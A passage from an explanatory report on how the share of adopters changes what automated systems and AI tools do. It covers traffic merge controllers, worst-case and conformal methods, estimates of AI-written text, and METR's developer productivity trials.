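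Each automated car acts as a moving traffic light. It stops before the merge, holds back the human drivers behind it, and goes when there is room. The team used reinforcement learning to work out how long the cars should wait.

### Why the right wait depends on adoption

If a share $a$ of cars is automated, each automated car leads a group of $1/a$ cars on average, including itself. To explain the difficulty, Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a merge that jams whenever more than 11 cars enter at once. The number of groups that can safely enter together then depends on $a$.

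| Adoption share | Average group | One group goes | Two groups go | Four groups go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 cars | 10 cars | 20 cars, jam | 40 cars, jam |
| 20% | 5 cars | 5 cars | 10 cars | 20 cars, jam |
| 40% | 2.5 cars | 2.5 cars | 5 cars | 10 cars |

A controller trained at 10 percent adoption learns to send one group at a time. At 40 percent adoption, that would waste road capacity by putting 2.5 cars into a space that has room for 11. A controller trained at 40 percent learns to send four groups at a time, which at 10 percent would put 40 cars into the same space and cause a jam that is hard to clear.

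In the full simulation, a controller trained at 10 percent adoption did significantly worse at 40 percent than one trained at 40 percent. A developer could train a separate controller for each adoption level, but the cars would then need data on the current level to select the right one.

### Training across many shares

Vinitsky and colleagues also trained "universal" controllers, drawing a new adoption share at random from between 5 and 40 percent for each training run. One version let through about 100 fewer vehicles an hour than a specialist controller at 5 percent adoption and about 250 more at high shares. Even the worst universal controller let through more than the 1,550 vehicles an hour that passed without any control.

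A specialist would normally beat a generalist under the specialist's own conditions. The specialists for high shares probably lost because many of their training runs were unstable. Another universal controller, which also used radar data, let through about 1,850 vehicles an hour at every share. Specialists with the same data let through about 1,820 at 5 percent adoption and 2,030 at 40 percent, so this universal controller seems to have missed most of the benefit of extra adopters.

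The team did not test adoption above 40 percent, and they stopped all cars from changing lanes during training. When they allowed lane changes in a later test, flow fell sharply at low adoption. Human drivers moved into whichever lane was moving and got around the waiting cars. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest painting lines to forbid lane changes, and note that their simulator may exaggerate the problem because its cars change lanes instantly.

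Training across different adoption shares had varied the number of automated cars but not the way people drove around them. Better simulators would help, but Rahmani and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for mixed traffic mostly trains the automated car and does little to produce varied behaviour in the traffic around it. A developer can easily simulate a road with 80 percent adoption, but it is much harder to know how the other 20 percent of drivers would behave.

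More recent studies cover other adoption levels. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) reports results at junctions where at least 40 percent of vehicles are automated. Average delays were similar at 50 and 80 percent adoption (about 16 and 18 seconds), but the rate of traffic conflicts varied more at 40 to 50 percent than at higher shares. *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow* (2025) focuses on shares below 30 percent. Its adaptive rules for a reserved lane outperformed a fixed rule, but their performance declined as adoption rose. The rules could move an entry threshold by only one step a minute, and a single step could have a very large effect when many cars were automated.

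Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, simulated a traffic signal that learns, across the full range of adoption. Average safety violations fell from 5,540 with no automated cars to 4,817 at 40 percent adoption, then rose to 5,417 at 100 percent. They suggest that fully automated traffic may produce unexpected collective behaviour. But they ran each setting only 20 times, and the results varied widely. The rise of 600 is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

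### Planning for the worst share in a range

Training across shares aims for good results on average, so a controller can still do badly at one particular share. Worst-case optimisation instead chooses the action whose worst result is least bad:

$$\min_{u}\ \max_{a \in A}\ J(u, a).$$

Here $u$ is the action, $A$ is the set of adoption shares to prepare for, and $J$ is the cost. In the 11-car example, if $A$ contains 10, 20 and 40 percent, the controller has to send one group at a time. If the developer can rule out 10 percent, the controller can send two groups at a time, which doubles the flow at both remaining shares. A set that is too wide therefore wastes capacity, but one that is too narrow may leave out the share that occurs.

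Wei, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks*, apply the method to speed limits that only automated cars receive. Their controller repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the automated share and how far off the estimate could be, for example 35 percent, give or take 10 points.
2. It picks test shares across that range, such as 25, 35 and 45 percent.
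3. For each possible sequence of speed limits, it predicts the next 500 seconds of traffic at each test share and records the worst result.
4. It picks the sequence with the best worst result, applies the first speed limit in it, and takes new measurements.

An error of 10 points matters because the share affects both how many cars obey the limit and how much traffic the road can carry. If following gaps are in the middle of the ranges Wei and colleagues used, a lane carries about 2,250 vehicles an hour at 25 percent and 2,640 at 45 percent. In a simulation of a 7.5-kilometre road with a bottleneck, an ordinary controller designed for exactly 35 percent left pockets of slow traffic, while the worst-case controller removed almost all the congestion. According to Wei and colleagues, the ordinary controller slows traffic too late when fewer cars obey than expected.

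The set covers errors in measuring the share, but not changes caused by the controller. If drivers dislike being slowed down, they might switch the automation off, so that fewer cars would obey the limits. New measurements would eventually show this, but the prediction for the next 500 seconds would not include it.

### When the response itself is uncertain

A developer may also be unsure how people will respond to a model. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, apply worst-case optimisation to the distribution map, which describes that response. They start with a best guess at the map and consider every map within a distance $\rho$ of it. If the true map is one of these, the model's actual average loss can't exceed the calculated worst-case loss.

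They suggest two ways to choose $\rho$. A developer can list the responses that seem plausible and find the smallest $\rho$ that covers them all. Or, with a small sample from the new conditions, the developer can train models with several values of $\rho$ and keep the value whose model does best on the sample. In simulations with credit data, the worst-case method had an advantage when the best guess could be far off, but ordinary optimisation did better when the guess was exactly right.

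Xue and Sun measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(Q\,\Vert\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

which is a poor fit for adoption. For a single agent, a rise from 5 to 30 percent adoption is a distance of about 0.32. For 100 independent agents it is about 32. But a set with radius $\rho$ also includes cases in which any event that had a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$ becomes certain. At a radius of 32, that covers events with odds of about one in a hundred trillion, so a developer would have to prepare for almost anything. And if nobody had adopted at the time of the tests, the distance is infinite and no radius is large enough.

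*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) avoids the infinite distance by measuring how far probability has to move from the observed data. Its set can therefore include situations that never occurred in the tests, if they are similar enough to ones that did.

Another option is a much smaller set. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a "distribution atlas", a family of distribution maps that differ only in a few numbers, which the developer estimates from data. The adoption share could be one of those numbers, so the set would contain only changes that adoption could cause. But the developer would need to know how adopters and non-adopters behave.

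Worst-case methods can sacrifice performance when the worst case doesn't happen. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) compared ordinary and worst-case retraining on artificial data in which 80 percent of people belonged to one group and 20 percent to the other.

| Accuracy | Ordinary retraining | Worst-case retraining |
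|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 89% | 69% |
| Smaller group | 54% | 67% |
| Everyone | 83% | 68% |

If the smaller group were early adopters and the accuracy for each group stayed the same, the worst-case model would become the more accurate one overall only after adoption passed about 61 percent. Until then, users would get lower overall accuracy in exchange for protection against a level of adoption that might never be reached. Worst-case retraining also has its own convergence requirement, which is stricter than the ordinary one if the worst-case conditions respond more strongly to the model than the expected conditions do.

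### Using the current population as an input

A controller that is given the current adoption share doesn't need a single plan that works at every share. In the 11-car example, it could send one group at 10 percent, two at 20 percent and four at 40 percent. But if it used an estimate of 20 percent when the true share was 15 percent, it would send two groups averaging 6.7 cars each, or about 13 cars in total, and jam the merge.

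The share of adopters alone may not be enough, because adopters differ in how they respond. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at Amazon, where hundreds of thousands of automated ordering policies, each ordering one product, share limited delivery capacity. A planner announces a cost for using that capacity, and each policy calculates how much to order. The same cost can lead to very different totals depending on which products are active.

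Their system summarises each policy's recent history, sorts the policies into groups, and combines the groups according to their size. One model uses this summary to predict how much capacity the policies will use at a given cost, and another predicts the cost that would keep them within a given limit. The researchers trained both on simulated populations with many mixes of high-demand and low-demand products, so neither needs retraining when the mix changes.

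In tests where average weekly demand varied 30-fold, forecasts that used the summary had 16 to 19 percent less error than forecasts that ignored the mix, and the matching cost signals led to 20 to 51 percent fewer capacity violations. A sample of about 20,000 policies was enough to represent 500,000. On real records from a period with reduced capacity, the forecasts were off by 11.1 percent on average, compared with 18.1 percent for a model that used only overall totals. A simple correction based on early real data reduced the error to 6.9 percent.

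These results come from one supply chain, and the real-world test covered forecasts but not the cost signals. Wang and colleagues also didn't test changes in adoption share. The ordering policies follow fixed rules, so the simulator can reproduce their reactions to any cost. But commuters may learn, copy one another or stop using a tool, and a summary of their past behaviour might not reveal these changes in time.

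### Safety margins that change the traffic

An automated car can protect itself against bad predictions by keeping a margin around another car's predicted position. Conformal prediction is a standard way to choose that margin. The developer records past prediction errors and sets the margin equal to one of the larger ones. For 85 percent reliability with 250 recorded errors, the margin is the 214th smallest error. The next error has at least an 85 percent chance of being no larger than the margin if it comes from the same conditions as the recorded errors.

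Using the margin can break that condition. A car that leaves more room drives differently, other cars react, and their movements may become harder or easier to predict. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this endogenous distribution shift and deal with it by repeating the calculation. The car drives with the current margin $q$ while the developer records new errors and calculates a new margin $\hat q$ from them. The next margin is a blend of the two,

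$$q_{\text{next}} = (1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\,\hat q,$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The developer stops when the margin barely changes.

The proof that this converges resembles the one for repeated retraining. Suppose a change in traffic conditions changes the calculated margin by at most $L_1$ times as much, and a change in the margin changes traffic conditions by at most $L_2$ times as much. If $L_1L_2 < 1$, each round produces a smaller change than the last, and both the margin and the other cars' reactions converge. The reliability guarantee then applies to the conditions that the car helps to create.

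Adoption could break the assumption about $L_1$. Suppose prediction errors are always 1 metre for cars driven by people and 5 metres for automated cars, and the target is 85 percent reliability. At 14 percent adoption, a margin of 1 metre is enough, because it covers 86 percent of cars. At 16 percent adoption it covers 84 percent, so the margin has to rise to 5 metres. The margin changes by 4 metres, but the earth mover's distance between the two sets of errors is only 0.08 metres, so $L_1$ is at least 50.

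Binny and Dixit tested the method in simulations with two or three vehicles that react to one another. They counted a run as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

| | Two vehicles: collisions | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: collisions | Three vehicles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43% | 57% | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Margin calculated once | 0% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
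| Margin recalculated until stable | 0.5% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Same, with the predictor retrained each round | 1.5% | 97% | 0% | 97% |

With two vehicles, the margin that was calculated only once was too cautious, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three, it was too small, and other vehicles were outside it 40 percent of the time, against a target of 10 percent. Recalculating the margin reduced this to 11 percent, and retraining the predictor as well reduced it to 7 percent.

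Without retraining, however, the three-vehicle margins had not settled, since they began to change again when the researchers continued past the stopping point. The early rounds are also a problem outside a simulator, because the process starts with no margin and the guarantee applies only at the end. A further rise in adoption would change the conditions and require new rounds.

### A rule that is safe for one population

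Sometimes a designer can't control the automated agents but can set the rules they work under. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a rule that is safe for one population of AI agents is also safe for another. In each game, three agents decided how much of their own resources to give towards a shared target. If they fell short, a rule determined which of them to eliminate. Chen ran 33,924 games with five rules, seven AI models and 228 combinations of resources and targets.

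The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated under each rule for three of the models, and the highest figure for any of the seven.

| If the group falls short | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Highest of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate everyone, but only at the end | 41 | 23 | 0 | 41 |
| Eliminate one agent at random | 16 | 40 | 21 | 40 |
| Let the agents vote | 18 | 76 | 47 | 76 |
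| Eliminate the poorest | 48 | 71 | 46 | 71 |
| Eliminate the richest | 9 | 37 | 58 | 58 |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for four other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. If a service's users switched models, a rule chosen for the old model could become the least safe one available.

Worst-case optimisation selects random elimination because its worst result is the lowest, at 40 percent against 41 percent for eliminating everyone at the end. But random elimination is not the safest rule for any of the seven models, and averaged across them it eliminates about twice as many agents. A designer who knew which models were in use could do much better.

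Whatever the population, eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule in any of the 228 situations, so a designer could reject it without knowing which models would take part. Chen proposes approving rules only for a stated context and population, and monitoring them afterwards. The game is highly simplified and the models are no longer the newest, so the percentages are weak evidence about real deployments. The study also doesn't show what happens as a population shifts gradually from one model to another.

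### Fallback modes

A system can also have a fallback mode, a simpler way of operating when adoption is outside the range its developers tested. The best fallback for the bridge merge may be an ordinary traffic light. In the simulation by Vinitsky and colleagues, a traffic light did as well as the best automated cars at 40 percent adoption, and it needs no adopters. But a city would have to install and maintain the light, and might not do so if the cars seemed to make it unnecessary.

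A system that falls back to another method when adoption is low needs a threshold for switching, and the right threshold depends on the place and the technology. *CVLight* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2022) reviewed methods for timing traffic lights with data from connected vehicles, which report their position and speed. The share of connected vehicles a method needed to beat its comparison, often ordinary signal timing, ranged from zero, for a method that also used sensors in the road, to 40 percent. A city would therefore have to find the threshold for its own junctions. Two thresholds would work better than one. For example, the signals could switch to ordinary timing below 20 percent and back only above 30, so that small changes in traffic don't make them switch repeatedly.

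The trigger also has to act before the bridge merge jams, because once it has jammed, holding cars back helps only after a long period of low arrivals. A trigger based on the number of cars entering the merge could act in time, and it would work even if nobody knew the adoption share.

Switching to a fallback can itself cause trouble if many systems do it at once. Two such fallbacks were the Virginia data centres' switch to backup power and the German solar inverters' cut-off at 50.2 hertz. Randomised delays or a gradual response reduce the danger.

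Finally, the fallback has to work in the conditions that exist after adoption. A common fallback is to hand control back to people, but they may have lost some of their skill, and in a line of cars using cruise control the handover can come during sharp braking. A test done before the automation was introduced would not show how well people cope in these conditions.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | What it leaves uncovered |
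|---|---|---|---|
| Training across shares | The simulator is realistic at every share | Some performance at particular shares | Shares outside the training range and new human behaviour |
| Worst-case optimisation | The true share or response is in the chosen set | Performance when the worst case doesn't happen | Anything outside the set |
| Using the population as an input | Current data describe who is present and how they respond | Data collection and varied training populations | Wrong estimates and people who change how they respond |
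| Repeated conformal prediction | Margins and reactions affect each other weakly | New data in every round | The early rounds and later rises in adoption |
| Approving rules for each population | The tested population matches the one in use | New tests when the population changes | Untested mixtures of agents |
| Fallback mode | The trigger works in time and the fallback suits present conditions | Spare equipment and practice | Many systems switching together |

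A designer can combine several of these. Suppose the bridge controller estimates that between 35 and 45 percent of cars are automated. Sending four groups at once would be right at 40 percent, but at 35 percent it would put 11.4 cars into the merge and jam it. Sending three is safe across the range but loses a quarter of the flow if the share is actually 40 percent. If the estimate fell below the range the developer had tested, the traffic light could take over. A more precise estimate would recover some of the lost flow, but it would not show whether human drivers had started changing lanes to get around the waiting cars.

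## How can adoption and its effects be measured?

A traffic controller that adjusts to the adoption share needs an estimate of it, as does anyone checking whether an old safety test still applies. AI-assisted writing is especially hard to count because the text is usually unlabeled and its author may not want to admit using AI. Several research groups have therefore used word choice to estimate the share of AI-assisted text. Measuring the effects of adoption is even harder. It requires a comparison with non-adopters, but adoption affects them too, and in some jobs few people are still willing to work without AI.

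### Estimating the share from word counts

Programs that judge whether AI wrote a particular text make many mistakes. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, instead estimate the share of AI text in a large collection without classifying any single text. They studied peer reviews, the reports that help a conference decide which papers to accept. In their model, each sentence comes from the mixture

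$$(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q,$$

where $P$ is the distribution of sentences that people write, $Q$ is the distribution of sentences that AI writes, and $\alpha$ is the share of sentences that AI wrote or substantially changed. They estimate $\alpha$ in three steps:

1. They count how many sentences contain each adjective in reviews from before ChatGPT's release. These frequencies determine $P$.
2. They have a language model review papers under the same instructions and count the adjectives in its sentences. These frequencies determine $Q$.
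3. They find the $\alpha$ that makes the new reviews most probable, by maximising the log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl((1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\bigr).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the sentences in the new reviews. If a sentence $x$ contains an adjective, that adjective contributes its probability of being present, and otherwise its probability of being absent. $P(x)$ is the product of these probabilities over all the adjectives.

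With a single word, the method reduces to simple arithmetic. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 21 percent of AI sentences. If it appears in 5 percent of new sentences, then

$$\alpha = \frac{5 - 1}{21 - 1} = 20\%.$$

Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with a known share of AI text, and its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. For the machine-learning conference ICLR, the estimate rose from 1.6 percent in the last reviews before ChatGPT to 10.6 percent a year later. It was highest, at 16.9 percent, for a conference on language processing, and it didn't rise significantly for the *Nature* family of journals. Using ChatGPT only to correct grammar barely changed the estimate, so $\alpha$ leaves out such light use. $\alpha$ also differs from the share of reviewers who use AI. For example, if half of reviewers use AI for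 a fifth of their sentences, $\alpha$ is 10 percent.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, count papers with any sign of AI help, and their method doesn't need $Q$. Let $q$ be the fraction of new texts that contain a certain word, and $p$ the fraction that would contain it without AI, which they extrapolate from 2018–2022. Since an AI-assisted text can't contain the word with a probability above 1,

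$$\text{AI-assisted share} \ge \frac{q - p}{1 - p}.$$

The word "these" appeared in 50 percent of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33 percent, so AI had helped with at least 25 percent of them. To get closer to the true share, Holzwarth and colleagues look for texts that contain at least one word from a long list. If the list is long enough, nearly every AI-assisted text will contain a listed word. By this method, 89 percent of biomedical papers showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025. In passages of equal length, the share was 68 percent for discussion sections and 32 percent for methods sections.

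*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 24 percent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The share was 11.6 percent on the most widely linked sites and 27.5 percent on the least linked. Because these studies count different units (sentences, papers and web pages), comparing their figures wouldn't show which group of writers uses AI most.

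### How the estimates go wrong

A mixture estimate depends on how researchers produce their sample of AI text. Holzwarth and colleagues note that two studies of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 35 and 18 percent, and they attribute the difference to the studies' different prompts and models.

The sample also goes out of date. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tracked word use in 2.5 million papers and found that "delve", which early ChatGPT used often, was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Newer models use the word less, according to *Beyond Via* (2026). Authors may be avoiding it too, since *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) dates the start of the decline to spring 2024, about when researchers identified "delve" as a sign of AI writing.

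Suppose that AI's share of sentences doubles from 20 to 40 percent, while newer models use "commendable" in 6 percent of their sentences instead of 21. The word then appears in 3 percent of all new sentences, and anyone who still uses the old $Q$ will estimate that AI's share has fallen from 20 to 10 percent.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, found that AI's share of the text in consumer complaints, press releases and job postings appeared to level off in 2024, at up to 24 percent for corporate press releases. They couldn't tell whether adoption had stopped growing or AI text had become harder to recognise.

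Human writing changes too. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that several words that ChatGPT uses unusually often became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release. If people started using "commendable" in 3 percent of their own sentences, the old $P$ and $Q$ would give an AI share of 10 percent for a collection with no AI text. These changes in human and AI writing are themselves endogenous shifts.

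The method behind the 89 percent figure is also sensitive to changes in human vocabulary, because its word lists are so long that most human-written papers contain a listed word. In an invented example, if 90 percent of papers would contain a listed word without AI and 98.9 percent now do, the formula gives 89 percent. If changes in human vocabulary had raised the 90 percent to 95 percent, the correct answer would be 78 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such changes to be smaller and slower than the effects of AI editing. They also cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70 percent of researchers used AI for writing in mid-2025.

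A good way to check a method that estimates the share of AI-written text is to apply it to texts from before ChatGPT, when the true share was close to zero. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (Wu and Yao, 2026) reports this check for papers from 2021. The estimated AI share averaged 4.4 percent, but it was below 1 percent in mathematics and 17 percent in economics and management, where people already wrote more like ChatGPT. Using separate word frequencies for each country and field reduced the spread between groups by about two thirds.

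Researchers can also correct for false alarms. If a method flags a fraction $f$ of human texts and a fraction $s$ of AI texts, then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{s - f},$$

which has the same form as the calculation for "commendable". Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, needed this correction because Liang's method gave an AI share of 13.1 percent for computer-science review papers from 2020–2022. After correction, the estimate for review papers from 2025 was 28.2 percent. A commercial detector that had flagged none of the older papers put it at 43.3 percent, so good results on old texts don't guarantee agreement on new ones.

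Estimates of AI use may be more reliable for trends than for levels. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, estimated an average AI share of 18 percent for 2022 and 39 percent for 2026. The 2022 estimate is too high, because very few applicants can have used AI that year, but a second method found a similar rise.

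### Surveys, usage logs and registers

Surveys can cover every tool a person uses, but the answers depend heavily on the question. *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) describes a university survey in which 85 percent of administrative staff said they used at least one AI service, a higher share than among students or faculty. But only 16 percent of staff used AI at least weekly, compared with 22 percent of faculty and 44 percent of students.

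Survey results also depend on whether firms or workers are asked. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares European surveys of firms and workers from 2024. Slovenian firms reported about as much AI use as German and Austrian firms, but Slovenian workers reported about half as much. A firm may run AI systems that most employees never see, and employees may use chatbots without telling the firm.

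Usage logs measure adoption without relying on people's memory or honesty, though each log covers only one company's tool. *Signaling in the Age of AI* uses Freelancer.com's records to report that 64.6 percent of people with access to the site's new AI tool for cover letters tried it, but the tool wrote only 16.8 percent of all letters. The logs also recorded how long people spent on each draft, and most sent it with little or no editing.

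Registers are useful for tracking equipment that owners have to license or connect to a network, such as cars and solar panels. They can show where the equipment is, which helps if it causes problems only when many units are close together. But a vehicle register may not show whether drivers switch on an automated system, and it may leave out kits they add to older cars. Most software has no public register, so researchers had to infer German petrol stations' adoption of pricing software from their prices.

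### Why an ordinary trial misses spillovers

Researchers usually measure a tool's effect with a randomised trial, which gives the tool to people chosen at random and compares them with everyone else. In the original commuting example, such a trial always shows a 5-minute saving but does not measure the delay that app users cause, because that delay affects users and non-users equally.

The data from Freelancer.com suggest a similar problem. Only people on certain membership plans could use the cover-letter tool. *Signaling in the Age of AI* estimates that access raised an applicant's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5 percent, though this result is not robust. The study found no change in the total number of interviews or hires, so the gain, if real, may have reduced other applicants' chances. The link between tailored letters and replies also weakened, which affected even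 people who wrote their own letters.

### Varying the share between groups

To measure spillovers, an experiment has to compare groups with different adoption shares. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, analyse a method called a randomised saturation design. For the route app, it would work as follows:

1. Choose cities far enough apart that traffic in one doesn't affect the others.
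2. Randomly assign each city an adoption share, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent.
3. Within each city, give the app to that share of commuters, chosen at random.
4. Compare people with and without the app in the same city, and compare both groups with people in the cities that have no app.

Let $Y(1,a)$ be the average outcome for people with the tool in a group where a share $a$ has it, and $Y(0,a)$ the average for people without it. Then

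$$\text{direct effect} = Y(1,a) - Y(0,a),$$

$$\text{spillover effect on non-adopters} = Y(0,a) - Y(0,0),$$

$$\text{total effect} = aY(1,a) + (1-a)Y(0,a) - Y(0,0).$$

For the commuters, these effects in minutes per trip are:

| Adoption share | Direct effect | Spillover on non-adopters | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5 | +2.5 | +1.25 |
| 50% | −5 | +5 | +2.5 |
| 75% | −5 | +7.5 | +3.75 |
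| 100% | No non-adopters to compare | No non-adopters | +5 |

An ordinary trial measures only the direct effect. Comparing cities where everyone has the app with cities where nobody does would measure the total effect at full adoption, but not the effects at partial adoption. In the example with back-street shortcuts, the average trip was shortest at 25 percent adoption, but this comparison would show only that the app makes trips 5 minutes longer.

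*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design to test a French programme that helped young, educated people find work. The researchers randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to offer the programme to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible job seekers. After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But the gains didn't last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of job seekers without the programme, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme had very little net benefit, which an ordinary trial within each town could have missed.

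### What a saturation experiment costs

The drawback is lower precision. Suppose there are $C$ cities with $n$ commuters each, and a fraction $f$ of the cities have adoption share $a$ while a fraction $\psi$ have no app. Baird and colleagues show that when researchers compare app users at share $a$ with people in the cities without the app, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{nC}\left[n\rho\left(\frac{1}{f}+\frac{1}{\psi}\right) + (1-\rho)\left(\frac{1}{af}+\frac{1}{\psi}\right)\right]}.$$

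Here $v$ is the variance of trip times, and $\rho$ is the part of that variance that comes from differences between cities.

An experiment might cover 100 cities with 1,000 commuters each, a standard deviation of 10 minutes and $\rho = 0.1$. If half the cities have no app and half have 50 percent adoption, the standard error is about 0.64 minutes. If the experiment instead divides the cities equally among five adoption shares, the standard error rises to about 1 minute, and the total effect of 1.25 minutes at 25 percent adoption would be hard to distinguish from chance. Recruiting ten times as many commuters in each city would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between cities.

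Researchers who only want to know whether an effect rises or falls with adoption can vary the share of people treated in each group between two values. Baird and colleagues find that the best pair is about 15 and 85 percent when people in the same group are no more alike than people in different groups, and further apart otherwise. Testing whether the trend is a straight line requires at least three shares. Cai and Pouget-Abadie (2022), in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference*, prove that if there are no spillovers, the best design is simpler, either randomising whole groups or randomising people within every group at the same share.

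Some systems can't be divided into separate groups. Continental Europe has one synchronised power grid, so an experiment in one German town couldn't show what would happen if every town's solar panels disconnected together. Researchers also control who gets an offer but not who accepts it, and people may be more likely to accept if their neighbours have. The share of people who get an offer may differ from the planned share. Baird and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers offered a programme to 80 percent of the households in their sample but had sampled only every fourth household, so 20 percent of the neighbourhood received an offer.

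### When few people will work without AI

Even an ordinary trial needs people who are willing to go without the tool. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has had increasing difficulty finding such people in software development.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent. Tasks on which AI was allowed took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, yet afterwards the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time.

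METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported the following changes in task time when AI was allowed:

| Developers | Estimated change | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New | −4% | −15% to +9% |

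Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of the participants who answered a survey, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

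Withholding tasks that AI speeds up from a trial probably makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them. The true saving is 25 percent. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be about 14 percent. Now suppose a better AI cuts the time for the same five tasks by 80 percent, and the developer withholds all five. The trial will show no saving, even though the true saving has risen to 40 percent.

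Unfinished tasks may add to the bias. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Other problems could have different effects. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks because they had AI, so time saved may not measure the value of the extra work.

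METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the missing developers and tasks, but the trial can't separate their effect from that of the pay cut. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

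METR is considering several other ways to measure the effect:

- **Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay.** More developers might agree to work without AI for a short time.
- **Fixed tasks.** Developers couldn't withhold tasks that the researchers had chosen, but such tasks may not resemble their normal work.
- **Randomising developers instead of tasks.** Each person would use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the withholding of tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.
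- **Records of ordinary work.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4 percent of the code changes on GitHub, for example. Such records show how much people use AI, but not how long the work would have taken without it.
- **Tests of AI agents working alone.** These show what the agents can do, but not how much time they save people.
- **Questionnaires.** These are cheap and don't require anyone to give up AI.

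Questionnaires have their own biases. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable in the work they produced, depending on the question's wording. Only about 2 percent of the people METR contacted by email responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's staff, who knew how much developers in the first trial had overestimated their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group.

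Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated it. Controlled trials remain a useful check on such estimates, but METR warns that they may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

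## Can adoption be slowed, steered or limited?

Holding adoption down can be much easier than reversing it. In the earlier model of a tool whose appeal grows with use, a small improvement raised adoption from 7 to 96 percent. If a government had imposed a charge on the day of the improvement, so that the tool's basic appeal rose only to −2.6 instead of −2.5, adoption would have settled at about 18 percent. After the jump, the same charge would change adoption very little, and reversing the jump would take a charge more than nine times as large.

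Authorities rarely know where such a tipping point is. In practice they limit what they can control, such as the number of early users, the timing of devices, or the software on a school laptop.

### Staged release in Utah

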